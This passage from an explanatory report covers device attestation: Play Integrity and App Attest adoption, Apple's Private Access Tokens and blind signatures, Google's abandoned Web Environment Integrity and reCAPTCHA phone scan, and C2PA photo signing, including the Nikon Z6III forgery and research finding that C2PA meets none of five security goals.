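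Some Mac developers wanted the feature. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Simon Støvring, who expected it to protect the servers behind an app's "intelligence and sharing features". An altered app or a script that calls an AI service could leave a small developer with a large bill.

### Who checks the evidence and who sets the rules

The services divide the work differently from key attestation on its own:

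| | Key attestation alone | Play Integrity | App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the device's evidence | The bank's server | Google | Apple; the bank's server then checks Apple's certificate |
| Who decides which systems qualify | The bank, for phones with keys under Google's root | Google | Apple |
| What the bank can adjust | Accepted boot keys, boot states and patch levels | Which labels and signals it requires, and how it responds | Accepted app versions, required Mac protections, and how it responds |
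| When the vendor takes part | When it issues or revokes keys | At every check | When an app registers a key, or the bank requests the fraud metric |

The three Pixel phones from the earlier example show how much detail a Play Integrity label leaves out. The stock phone can meet the device tier, and the strong tier if it is up to date. The phone with GrapheneOS and the phone with an unlocked bootloader can meet only the basic tier, although their hardware certificates differ greatly. The bank can't ask Google to add GrapheneOS to the device tier for its customers, but it can also request the hardware certificate and admit GrapheneOS through its own allowlist, because any Android developer can use key attestation.

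With Play Integrity, Google checks the certificates, responds to leaked keys and maintains the list of certified systems. It can also change a phone's verdict when it detects excessive activity, or base a temporary verdict on other signals when hardware evidence is unavailable. This spares the bank from making these decisions, but its app may start refusing some customers without any change to the bank's own rules.

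Google also limits each app to 10,000 Play Integrity requests a day by default. A large bank would exceed that quickly, but according to Google, developers who publish on Google Play can ask for a higher limit.

### How many apps use the checks

In its review of 2025, Google reported that apps made more than 20 billion Play Integrity checks a day. That figure doesn't show how many apps use the service or how much abuse the checks prevent.

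MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, measured adoption independently. They searched 125,421 Android apps from Google Play, downloaded in April 2025, for traces of either Google service. These percentages follow from their counts:

| Type of app | Number of apps | Play Integrity, with or without SafetyNet | SafetyNet only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a million downloads | 69,312 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 86.7% |
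| Banking | 12,847 | 2.5% | 7.8% | 89.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 2.2% | 7.3% | 90.5% |
| Government | 814 | 2.0% | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| Games | 20,000 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 95.0% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 2.0% | 7.2% | 90.9% |

The 2.5% figure for banking apps is lower than bank customers' experience might suggest. The study counted any app with "bank" in its technical name and gave a tiny lender's app the same weight as one with ten million users. Many apps in the collection may also be out of date. More than half of the government apps had gone over two and a half years without an update, and only nine had moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity. A few very popular apps could account for most of Google's 20 billion daily checks.

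Even these percentages may overstate deliberate use, because the search detected only the presence of code, not whether the app acts on a verdict. Of 7,323 apps that contained Play Integrity code, 2,393 had it only in components from other companies, while 341 had it only in the developer's own code. Google's sign-in component, Firebase Authentication, appeared in more than half. Such a component may use the check to protect its maker's servers without protecting payments in a bank's app.

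The study found SafetyNet far more often than Ibrahim and colleagues did, who counted only 62 apps that tried to use it against tampering. Bundled components may also help explain this difference. Banking apps that relied on SafetyNet should have failed when Google shut it down. MacDonald and Herwig infer that banking apps still containing its code either did not need the result for anything essential or let customers through when the check failed.

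The evidence on adoption is less direct for iPhones. In *SoK*, Steinböck, Troost and colleagues (2025) compared the Android and iPhone versions of 2,646 popular apps, counting App Attest and Play Integrity among several defences against tampering. The iPhone versions had about half as many types of protection, but that count includes measures such as jailbreak detection, so it doesn't show what share of apps use App Attest.

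### Google's 80% figure

Google's main claim about effectiveness is that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Elliott published the figure in December 2024, before the hardware requirements applied to every app, so it cannot show whether the stricter tiers helped. Elliott and Lynch (2025) repeated the same figure after the change.

Neither post defines unauthorised use or explains how Google measured it. Elsewhere, Google uses the similar term "unauthorized access" for people who did not install or buy an app through Google Play. If the 80% figure refers to them, it means fewer people use unofficial copies. That matters to a company selling games but is weak evidence about theft from bank accounts.

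The comparison is also between different apps, not the same apps before and after they adopted the check. MacDonald and Herwig found that adopters differed clearly from other apps in popularity and in their other security checks. In their random sample, 22 of 255 apps with one to ten million downloads used Play Integrity, compared with 24 of 2,864 apps with one to nine downloads. Among banking apps, 86.0% of those using Play Integrity also looked for signs that someone had taken full administrative control of the phone, compared with 51.6% of the rest. The shares that checked for tampering while running were 89.4% and 58.5%.

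These differences could bias Google's figure in either direction. Adopters' other defences may have prevented some of the abuse, in which case 80% overstates Play Integrity's effect. Popular apps may also attract more attackers, which could make the figure too low.

A developer could get a better answer by testing the check in a single app. Google already advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before acting on them, which would provide a baseline. The developer could then enforce the check for a random half of users and compare fraud losses and the number of legitimate customers turned away in the two groups.

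## How websites check a device: anonymous tokens, Web Environment Integrity and reCAPTCHA's phone scan

A bank can build Play Integrity or App Attest into its own app, but people usually visit a ticket shop or news site through another company's browser, and many of them have no account. The site is also usually trying to answer a simpler question than the bank, such as whether 5,000 new visitors are 5,000 people with devices or one script.

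Signing every visit with one hardware key would make people easy to track across sites, and they could not delete a key that the manufacturer built into a chip the way they delete cookies. TPMs and Android phones reduce the tracking problem by using several attestation keys.

In 2022 Apple introduced a token that shows only that some genuine device passed a check. Google proposed a more detailed check for browsers in 2023 and dropped it within months. In 2026 Google began asking some visitors to scan a code with a phone. How well each design works and whom it harms depend largely on what happens to visitors whose devices cannot pass.

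### Private Access Tokens

Apple introduced Private Access Tokens with iOS 16 and macOS Ventura. In *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens*, Pauly (2022) showed developers two iPhones signing in to the Financial Times. The one running iOS 15 got a CAPTCHA, while the one running iOS 16 signed in without one.

The tokens follow Privacy Pass, which the IETF published as three documents in June 2024. RFC 9576 sets out the roles, RFC 9577 covers how a website asks for a token, and RFC 9578 covers how a device obtains one. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (RFC 9576; Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) calls the party that checks the device the "attester", but explains that it does the job of the verifier in RFC 9334. In Apple's system, an Apple server is the verifier, and a separate company, the issuer, signs the tokens.

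The first two issuers were Cloudflare and Fastly, which carry traffic for many websites. Pauly's talk and a Cloudflare announcement by Tatoris and Guerreiro, *Private Access Tokens*, describe the exchange:

1. The website sends the browser a challenge that names an issuer the site trusts.
2. The iPhone prepares a request for a token, disguises its contents and sends it to Apple.
3. Apple checks certificates from the phone's Secure Enclave, whether the owner's Apple ID is in good standing, and whether the phone is asking for tokens at a normal rate.
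4. If the phone passes, Apple forwards the request to the issuer, which signs it without learning which phone it came from.
5. The iPhone removes the disguise and gives the finished token to the website.
6. The website checks the signature with the issuer's public key and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

The design splits the information between the parties:

| Party | What it learns | What the design hides from it |
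|---|---|---|
| Website | The visitor's IP address, the page requested, and that some device passed | Which device passed, and whether two tokens came from the same one |
| Apple | The device and its Apple ID | Which website the person is visiting |
| Issuer | That Apple approved a request | The device, and the contents of the token |

Cloudflare often has two of these roles, because it handles a website's traffic and also issues the token. It then knows the site and the IP address but still not the device. Tatoris and Guerreiro add that Apple does not learn the visitor's IP address. But the standard, by Davidson and colleagues, lists IP addresses among the things a verifier may see, and a phone that contacts Apple directly will reveal its address unless a relay hides it.

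On the day Apple announced the feature, Tatoris and Guerreiro predicted that the tokens would remove nearly 100% of the CAPTCHAs that Cloudflare showed to people with supported Apple devices.

### Signing a token without seeing it

In step 4, the issuer signs data it cannot read, producing what Fastly's *Private Access Tokens* calls a blinded signature. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* specifies two ways to issue tokens. In one, only the holder of the issuer's private key can check a token. Apple uses the other, which is based on RSA signatures and lets anyone with the public key check a token.

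As an example with small numbers, suppose the issuer publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. To sign a message, it raises the message to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder. To check a signature, anyone can cube it, divide by 55 and see whether the remainder is the message. This works because cubing and taking the 27th power undo each other when only the remainder after dividing by 55 is kept.

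The phone wants a signature on the message 8:

1. It picks a secret blinding factor, 2.
2. It multiplies the message by the cube of that factor: 8 × 2³ = 64. Dividing 64 by 55 leaves 9, so the phone sends 9.
3. The issuer signs 9. Dividing 9²⁷ by 55 leaves 4, so it returns 4.
4. The phone divides by its blinding factor: 4 ÷ 2 = 2. This is the signature.
5. The website cubes the signature and gets 8, which matches the message.

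This works because signing turned 2³ back into 2, so the issuer's answer was the real signature multiplied by 2. Only the phone had the number to divide by.

Suppose the issuer recorded the exchange and later sees the token with message 8 and signature 2. Its record contains only the numbers 9 and 4. Another phone could have sent the same 9 by choosing message 7 and blinding factor 8, since 7 × 8³ also leaves a remainder of 9. That phone would have turned the answer 4 into 28, a valid signature on 7. Every message the scheme can use has a blinding factor that produces 9, so the record fits all of them equally well, and a faster computer would not help the issuer tell which one it signed.

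Real issuers use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can split 55 into 5 × 11 and use those factors to calculate the secret number. They also sign a scrambled hash of the message. If they signed the message itself, a cheat could choose a signature, such as 2, and cube it to find a message that it fits.

### What can still identify a visitor

The arithmetic hides the link between a request and a token, but information around the token can restore it.

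An issuer might attach extra data to a token, such as a fraud score. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single yes-or-no value would be enough to track one person, because the issuer could set it to "yes" for that person and "no" for everyone else. With 33 of these values, it could give everyone on earth a different combination. For this reason, most types of Privacy Pass token allow no extra data. An issuer could get the same effect by signing one person's tokens with a key it uses for no one else, so devices need a way to confirm that everyone is receiving the same key.

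The choice of issuer can also reveal which website someone is visiting. If an issuer served only one clinic, Apple could tell that anyone requesting that issuer's tokens was visiting the clinic's site. Apple therefore requires each issuer to work with at least hundreds of servers, according to Pauly.

Timing is harder to deal with. If a site demands a token made for its latest challenge, only one phone may have asked that issuer for a token in the second before the visitor supplied it. Anyone who could compare the issuer's records with the site's could then probably match the request to the token. Tokens that a phone collected earlier avoid this problem.

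All of this assumes that companies in separate roles do not pool their records. The standard leaves it to others to enforce that.

### Untraceable tokens are easy to resell

Because an anonymous token reveals nothing about its owner, someone else can use it. In what Davidson and colleagues call a hoarding attack, many devices collect tokens and pass them to one client, which spends them all. A ticket shop could receive 10,000 valid tokens and have no way to tell that they came from 50 phones, because the tokens are designed to hide which device each one came from.

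The shop could require tokens made for its latest challenge, which would prevent stockpiling. But a bot could still forward each challenge to a phone as it arrives, and fresh tokens bring back the timing problem.

A party that can still identify the device therefore has to count its tokens. Pauly explains that Apple's server can limit how many tokens a device gets and look for signs that the device belongs to a phone farm. A developer who built a test site wrote on the forum page for Apple's *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens* that iOS 16 seemed to answer a challenge only once a minute, and asked whether Apple intended this.

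A limit of one token a minute would do little to deter a phone farm. A 100-euro phone running all year would supply 525,600 tokens and add about 0.02 cents to the cost of each. A limit of 100 tokens a day would raise that to about 0.27 cents, but it might also block people who open many pages. Even then, the cost would deter someone who posts millions of spam comments far more than someone who resells concert tickets at a profit of 50 euros each.

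Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proposed an older answer in 2004, called Direct Anonymous Attestation, which the makers of TPM chips adopted. The chip obtains a credential once and can then prove to any verifier that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It can also combine its secret with a website's name to produce a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit to that site but differs on other sites. The ticket shop could therefore count each device's requests without relying on Apple, but it would also recognise a returning device even if its owner had deleted every cookie. If the shop allows a new pseudonym on each visit, visits become untraceable again and it can no longer count requests from each device.

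### Visitors who have no token

Private Access Tokens need a recent Apple device with an Apple ID signed in. AppleInsider reported no mention of Android or Windows support at launch in 2022. Pauly told developers to treat the token as optional and never let it block the main page.

Davidson and colleagues go further, calling it critically important that websites otherwise open to the public accept several kinds of evidence, so that they don't discriminate against people who choose certain hardware or software. An issuer could, for example, give tokens both to genuine devices and to people who solve a CAPTCHA. But they point out that a token then provides no more assurance than the easiest way of getting it.

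That weakness has grown since 2022, because AI models now solve many CAPTCHAs. A bot that cannot pass the device check can try the puzzle instead. As long as a site offers the puzzle, the tokens keep out few additional bots. They mainly save Apple's customers from solving puzzles, which especially helps people whose disabilities make puzzles difficult. A site that dropped the puzzle would get more protection from the tokens, but it would also turn away everyone on an unsupported device.

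### Web Environment Integrity

In May 2023 Google engineers proposed a check that would cover more of the software between the website and the visitor. Wiser (2023) presented Web Environment Integrity (WEI) in *Intent to Prototype*, addressed to the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and several competing browsers. A website would ask the browser for a token, and the browser would get one from the platform's verifier, such as Google Play on Android. The signed token would show the site whether the verifier trusted the device. Google planned to start with Chrome on Android and with WebView, the component that displays web pages inside Android apps.

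Wiser's main argument was about privacy as well as fraud. Websites already try to recognise real people by fingerprinting, collecting details such as fonts and screen size until the combination is almost unique. Fingerprinting also lets sites track people, and Wiser hoped a more reliable and less revealing signal would replace it. The proposal's other aims included stopping fake ad views, fake popularity on social networks, bots that buy up concert tickets, and cheating in online games.

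These aims need different kinds of evidence, as Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* shows. A token that attests only to the device does little against fake advertising views, because one genuine phone could produce tokens for any number of browsers running elsewhere. Google's engineers suggested adding a signal that would let sites limit the number of tokens per device, which would force an attacker to buy more phones.

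Limits do not stop someone from cheating in a game, because that takes only one device. To stop cheating, the token would have to identify the browser, and the site would have to trust that browser to behave in a certain way. A browser has hundreds of settings, and extensions can change what it does with a page. The proposal promised that people could keep using extensions and modified browsers and still receive tokens. But a game can use the token to block a cheating extension only if browsers with the extension get a different token from those without it. A site that earns money from advertisements could use the same difference to refuse people who block them, though Google did not list this among its aims.

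### Withholding some of the tokens

Wiser shared the worry that websites would start to require tokens, and one of the proposal's stated goals was to let people keep browsing without them. Google's engineers suggested a holdback, in which Chrome would deliberately send no token in perhaps 5% or 10% of cases, even though the device could have passed. Websites could not tell these visitors from people whose browsers did not support WEI, so a site that refused everyone without a token would also turn away some Chrome users whose devices could have passed.

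Suppose 10,000 people and 1,000 bots visit the ticket shop. Every person has a supported phone, none of the bots can get a token, and Chrome withholds 10% of tokens. The shop gets 9,000 visitors with tokens and 2,000 without, half of whom are people. If it refuses all 2,000, it loses a tenth of its customers. It can instead let the 9,000 through and check the rest more closely. Bots make up 50% of that group, compared with 9% of all visitors, so the token is useful even though it can't establish whether any one visitor is a bot.

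Fraud specialists wanted more certainty than the holdback allowed. Wiser acknowledged that bad actors could hide in the holdback by sending no token, and that anti-fraud companies had told Google the holdback would make WEI less valuable to them. Rick Byers, another participant in the Chromium discussion, doubted that certainty was possible, since an attacker could connect a genuine, fully attested device to a monitor, keyboard and mouse controlled by an AI system. He suggested starting with a large holdback and shrinking it only if evidence showed benefits and no harm.

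Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, asked Google to retract the proposal, arguing that a holdback would cancel WEI's small benefit and still not stop sites from locking out particular browsers. The claim that it would cancel the benefit seems too strong, since the ticket shop gains something as long as bots have trouble getting tokens. Whether a site would still lock out browsers depends on how many customers it is prepared to lose. One person in the discussion pointed out that many banking apps already refused phones that failed SafetyNet.

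The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in *WEI? I'm a frayed knot* that Google had a conflict of interest over the holdback percentage. A small holdback would verify more ad clicks and let Google charge more for them, while a large one would mainly help competing browsers. Sites might also accept losing a small share of visitors, or tell them to reset their browser data until Chrome sent a token. If the ticket shop could get most of its lost customers back that way, the holdback would no longer discourage it from refusing the rest.

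EFF granted that there was "arguably some truth" to the benefits Google's engineers described. It did not want a ban on attestation, and suggested that voting-machine makers or human rights workers worried about spyware might have good uses for it. It objected to adding attestation to the web, where people can now tell a site whatever they like about their browser. Some privacy tools depend on that freedom to send a plausible but false description of the device.

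### Why the browser makers refused

It's FOSS reported that three of Chrome's competitors, Firefox, Brave and Vivaldi, opposed the proposal. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that any browser that follows common standards is part of the web, and that no single party should decide which browsers may connect. Snyder announced in *Web Environment Integrity* that Brave's browsers would not include WEI, even though they use Chromium's code.

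A refusal like Brave's might not have achieved much. Vivaldi's *NEW: What's happening with Google's new "dangerous" Web-Environment-Integrity specification* explained that a browser without WEI would have no tokens to show, so sites that required them would reject its users. Vivaldi also suggested that Google might encourage sites to require tokens by using WEI on its own services or by making it a condition of carrying Google's advertisements.

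A new browser would also start out untrusted and would have to persuade the verifiers, which Vivaldi expected to be Google on Android, Microsoft on Windows and Apple on the Mac. Linux had no obvious verifier. Byers asked in the Chromium discussion what WEI would mean for someone who builds a browser from source code, given that new browsers have always begun by imitating established ones. Wiser had no settled answer, but replied that a holdback might be the way to protect such people.

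Google dropped WEI in early November 2023 and removed its code from Chromium. Instead, it planned a narrower experiment in WebView that would not affect ordinary browsers.

Apple's tokens had drawn far less protest than WEI and stayed in use. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes one explanation from Thomas Claburn, that Safari has a much smaller share of the browser market than Chrome, so a site has less to gain by relying on Apple's system. Educated Guesswork described Apple's tokens as bad, but less so than WEI, because they attest to the device and not to the browser's behaviour.

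### Google's phone scan

Google Cloud Fraud Defense, launched on 22 April 2026, includes a check that needs no cooperation from browser makers. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a platform that scores visitors for risk and lets a business set separate rules for people and AI agents. An agent can prove its identity cryptographically, so a shop could let a known shopping agent compare prices. Heise online suggests that the shop might apply stricter rules when the agent tries to pay.

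Zhen says most people should never see a challenge because the system evaluates them in the background. The site shows the QR code only if a visit looks suspicious. Zhen expects the scan to make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile.

Mozilla and Brave could refuse to add WEI to their browsers, but they have no comparable way to block reCAPTCHA's phone scan, because the browser only has to display a QR code. The scan also requires a phone from people using Windows or Linux computers, whereas Google's first version of WEI would have covered only Android.

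Existing reCAPTCHA customers became Fraud Defense customers automatically, with the same prices and settings. Google says the platform protects more than 14 million domains, but that figure covers the whole service, not just sites that show QR codes. According to InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA*, businesses get up to 10,000 free assessments a month, so small sites can use it too.

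Google's help page for the scan lists the supported phones:

- **Android phones** need version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, the background software that Google supplies with certified Android.
- **iPhones and iPads** need iOS or iPadOS 15.0 or later. On versions 15.0 to 16.4, the owner also has to install a reCAPTCHA app.

The preparations began well before the launch. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an October 2025 copy of the help page that already listed a slightly older version of Play Services, 25.39.30, as a requirement.

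On that page, Google describes the scan as an experimental challenge in Preview, its label for cloud features that are not yet generally available. Visitors who cannot complete the scan can choose a visual or audio challenge instead. EFF still called the scan experimental when criticising it in July 2026.

### The figure of 51%

Zhen reports that Fraud Defense has reduced account takeovers by an average of 51%. The figure is Google's own and covers the whole platform. Zhen credits the reduction to combining information from the entire visit, from registration and login to payment, and does not connect it to the QR code.

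In the announcement, Google also doesn't say how many businesses the average covers, what protection they had before, or over what period it measured the change. Zhen introduced the QR challenge as new in the same announcement, so the 51% probably reflects older parts of the system almost entirely, and it isn't evidence of how well the phone scan works.

### What the scan checks

Neither Google's announcement nor its help page mentions attestation. The scan requires Play Services, which can send Google information about the phone. This requirement is consistent with attestation but does not prove that the scan uses it.

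Doctorow (2026), writing for EFF in *Google's new remote attestation scheme*, warned that companies would be able to block people who run versions of Android without Google's software. According to EFF, reCAPTCHA's phone scan uses an app, the camera and the phone's protected hardware to produce an attestation about the Android device. Android Authority had already reported that phones without Google's services would fail the test by default.

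GrapheneOS agrees that the purpose is hardware attestation, but says the phone scan currently works for its users who install Google Play in a sandbox, where it runs as an ordinary app without special privileges. This is a reason to doubt that Google requires an approved operating system yet.

A phone with GrapheneOS can earn only the basic label from Play Integrity, so a scan that required the device or strong label would reject it. If GrapheneOS's report is correct, Google required neither of those labels when the project tested the scan. Google could still be using the basic label, reading the phone's hardware certificate without acting on the boot state, or checking only that Play Services is present. The documented barrier for now is the lack of Google's software, which can block a person who has removed it even if the phone's hardware works properly.

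GrapheneOS regards the scan as a way to bring hardware attestation to computers that do not support it. It expects the rules to tighten until people without an iPhone or a certified Android phone lose access to sites that require the scan. This is plausible because Google changed the Play Integrity tiers for every app in May 2025, but Google has not committed to a similar change here in the announcement or the help page.

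The project also believes that Google intends to use Privacy Pass on Apple devices, but the help page does not confirm this. Private Access Tokens have been available since iOS 16.0, yet Google asks for an extra app on versions up to 16.4, so the current scan appears to need more than a token.

EFF calls the scan "every bit as bad as WEI was". The comparison holds for people with unsupported phones, who could be shut out of websites in either case. It is weaker for another of EFF's main complaints about WEI, that sites could refuse anyone who blocks ads. When someone scans a code on a laptop screen, the check can cover the phone but not the laptop's browser or its extensions, whereas WEI could have covered the browser displaying the page.

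The scan could be more intrusive in one respect. An Android phone with Play Services is often signed in to a Google account, so scanning a code could in principle connect an anonymous visit on a laptop to a named person. Google would not need to do this to run the check, and there is no evidence that it does. Apple and Cloudflare have published what each party learns from a Private Access Token, but Google's two pages contain nothing similar about the scan. InfoQ reports that Google changed reCAPTCHA's legal terms earlier in 2026, making the business that runs the website responsible for deciding how the service uses visitors' personal data. That business may have no information about the scan beyond what is on the help page.

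### The other buttons

A person without a supported phone can press the visual or audio button instead, but so can a bot. The phone scan therefore has the same weakness as a Privacy Pass issuer that accepts CAPTCHAs. Google may partly compensate by giving suspicious visitors harder puzzles or by weighing the result against other signals, but a site that admits everyone who solves a puzzle loses some of the benefit of checking phones.

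Google has also been testing a challenge that does not require a phone. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA challenge* (McNeal, 2026) describes how the visitor waves or makes other gestures at a webcam while Google's software tracks 21 points on the hand. This challenge also offers visual and audio puzzles as a fallback. Testers reportedly fooled it with a stock image of a person waving, fed to the browser through a virtual camera, a program that presents any picture or video as if it came from a webcam.

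## Signing photographs in the camera

A website usually cannot determine whether a picture it receives came from a camera or from a program imitating one. Some cameras now sign each photograph as they take it, so anyone who sees the file later can check its origin.

This reverses the usual approach to synthetic media, which is to label the fakes. Labels depend on the cooperation of the people who make the fakes, and someone who runs an open-source image generator at home can leave the label out. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* also predicts that skilled attackers will be able to remove or undermine every marking method it examined. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, cite research showing that when only AI-generated images carry labels, people wrongly assume that unlabelled ones are not AI-generated. Google therefore wants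 to sort images into those that come with proof of their origin and those that do not. A forger would then need to get a signature to pass off a fake as a verified photograph.

The main standard for these signatures is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support it in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The camera attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to the file. The manifest can name the camera, list later edits and disclose any use of AI. It also contains a hash of the image, which no longer matches if anyone changes the picture.

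AI image generators attach Content Credentials too, so a valid signature does not by itself mean that a camera took the picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that the signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the record is true.

### One photo on a Pixel 10

Suppose a woman photographs a flooded street with a Google Pixel 10 while the local phone network is down. From Lynch and Hanna's description, the phone signs her picture roughly as follows:

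1. While the phone is still online, its Titan M2 security chip creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The phone sends a key attestation, like the one a bank can request, to Google's certificate authority, the service that issues signing certificates.
3. Google checks that the phone is genuine, that it started a certified version of Android, how recent its security updates are, and that the request came from a registered camera app. It then issues a certificate for the key.
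4. When the woman presses the shutter, the camera app saves the photo and writes the manifest, including the hash of the image.
5. The phone signs the manifest with the private key and adds a signed timestamp.
6. The phone never uses that key again. The next photo gets a different key and certificate.

The manifest describes the picture as a "computational capture", the term for a photo from the phone's camera. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that many earlier systems labelled only AI-generated images, while the Pixel labels every photo. If the woman later edits the picture with the phone's AI tools, the label changes to show that.

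When a newspaper receives the file, its software can check the signature, compare the image with the hash, and confirm that the certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

The certificate may have expired by then, so the newspaper also needs evidence that the phone signed the photo while the certificate was valid. Cameras normally get a timestamp from a server, which the woman could not reach. The Pixel keeps a clock in a protected environment, separate from the one its owner can set, and corrects it regularly while online. This clock keeps time without a connection for as long as the phone stays on.

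Google uses each key only once to protect the photographer's privacy. If all her photos were signed with the same key, someone could connect a picture she posted under her own name with another she posted anonymously. Single-use keys prevent that, although other information in the files, such as location, could still connect them. Google says it cannot link the photos either. It does not ask for a Google account when it issues certificates, but the phone has to contact its certificate authority over the internet, and only Google's no-logging policy stops it from recording the phone's IP address.

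Google's certificate authority relies on Android to identify the camera app, just as a bank relies on it to identify the bank's app, so malware that controlled the operating system could defeat that check. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the credentials are only as reliable as the app and the operating system, and that both need current security updates.

### Assurance levels

The newspaper cannot inspect the woman's phone, so it relies on C2PA's conformance programme, which evaluates products in advance. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the applicant signs a legal agreement and documents how its product creates keys, stores them and prevents misuse. C2PA then sets the highest assurance level the product can reach, either 1 or 2. Each certificate records the level of one copy of the product, and that level may be lower than the maximum.

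According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, by the certificate authority SSL.com, Level 2 is stricter than Level 1 and requires controls backed by hardware.

Hardware matters because the person holding the camera may be the forger. On most PCs, the owner can replace or alter the program that signs photographs so that it labels an AI-generated image as a camera capture. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that PCs do very little to stop a different program from using the key without copying it. The report considers phones easier to secure because Android and iOS protect an app from other apps and from the phone's owner, and can attest that nobody has modified it. A Level 2 signature is stronger evidence largely because the owner has less control over what the device signs.

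The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2. Google said in September 2025 that Android was then the only platform where mobile apps could reach this level. Google's certificate authority also checks for certified Android, so a Pixel 10 running GrapheneOS should fail that check even though it has the same security chip. Another certificate authority could in principle recognise GrapheneOS by its boot key, as a bank can, if C2PA's rules allowed it.

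### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, through a beta service mainly for news organisations and professional creators. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

Horshack enabled signing on only one of his two Z6IIIs. As PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported, he used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" and moved its memory card to the signing camera. The Z6III's multiple-exposure mode can combine a new picture with one already on the card. Horshack selected the photograph of the graphic and took the new picture with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing visible, so the camera signed an image that showed only the graphic. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool accepted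 the signature.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. The suspension prevented more cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service.

Over the following weeks, Horshack generated an AI image of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and passed it through the same multiple-exposure mode. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* describes the signed result as an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

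The camera correctly signed a picture that another of its features had supplied, so Horshack did not have to break the cryptography or steal the key. Nikon could block this route by refusing to sign multiple exposures, as Horshack suggested, but it would also have to check every other feature that can load an existing image.

In September Nikon emailed its users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the service. Photographers therefore lost the proof attached to their genuine pictures. The forged ones continued to pass many checks because the available validation tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's images failed when he turned that check on.

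*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that Adobe's inspection tool was still reporting the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera as valid in 2026. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation, which the paper dates to November 2025.

Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026), and Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reported on 2 December that it had not returned. Canon launched a signing system for news organisations in May 2026. Fujifilm and Panasonic have endorsed the standard but have not released anything.

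### Five tests of the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues examined C2PA's specifications, a selection of validation tools and the conformance programme, and analysed the core protocols with a formal model. They identified two security goals that C2PA claims to meet and added three that they consider essential. In April 2026 they reported that the system met none of the five.

| Security goal | Does C2PA claim it? | What the researchers found | Their remedy |
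|---|---|---|---|
| Tools detect changes to the credentials | Yes | Tools may accept signatures from revoked certificates | Require tools to check for revocation |
| Tools detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | Someone with a compromised key can sign an altered file | Require tools to check for revocation |
| The camera and the tool agree on the time of signing | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp | Bind the timestamp securely to the content |
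| Different tools reach the same result | No | Approved tools contradict each other | Require consistent results |
| Tools detect any change to the file | No | Some parts of the file are unprotected | Protect the whole file |

The revocation problem began as a privacy measure. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional and allows only one method, in which the tool queries an online service about a particular certificate. The service's operator can then learn which certificate someone is looking at. Pixel phones use a separate certificate for each photo, so this could reveal which photo it is. The researchers would prefer tools to download a list of revoked certificates and check it privately, but C2PA forbids using such a list. The list might also become very long if every photo has its own certificate.

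The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. An honest timestamp service will supply only the current time, so the easiest fraud is probably to make an old photo look recent, such as by presenting last year's flood as today's.

Privacy is also the reason C2PA lets a camera exclude some data from the signature, so that the photographer can remove it later. The Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location. The researchers changed the location in a signed Pixel photo, and an approved tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. They propose additional signatures that would let a photographer remove the location but not replace it unnoticed.

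Some signed files have also stopped passing the checks without anyone altering them. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because certificates had expired. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

Golaszewski and colleagues also dispute the value of C2PA's certification, which C2PA's *FAQs* describe as a conformance and security evaluation with stringent requirements. They found that the programme relied largely on what companies reported about their own products, without examining the source code or testing how the products worked. They call for independent audits.

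The researchers found that C2PA misses all five goals, but a signature can still reveal a changed pixel if nobody has compromised the camera or its key, because the picture will no longer match the hash. The failures help someone who has a compromised certificate or wants to change the apparent time or place. The time and place can matter as much as the picture in a court case or a news report, and the researchers advise against relying on C2PA for either. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specifications, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 in April addressed none of their remaining concerns.

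### Photographing a screen

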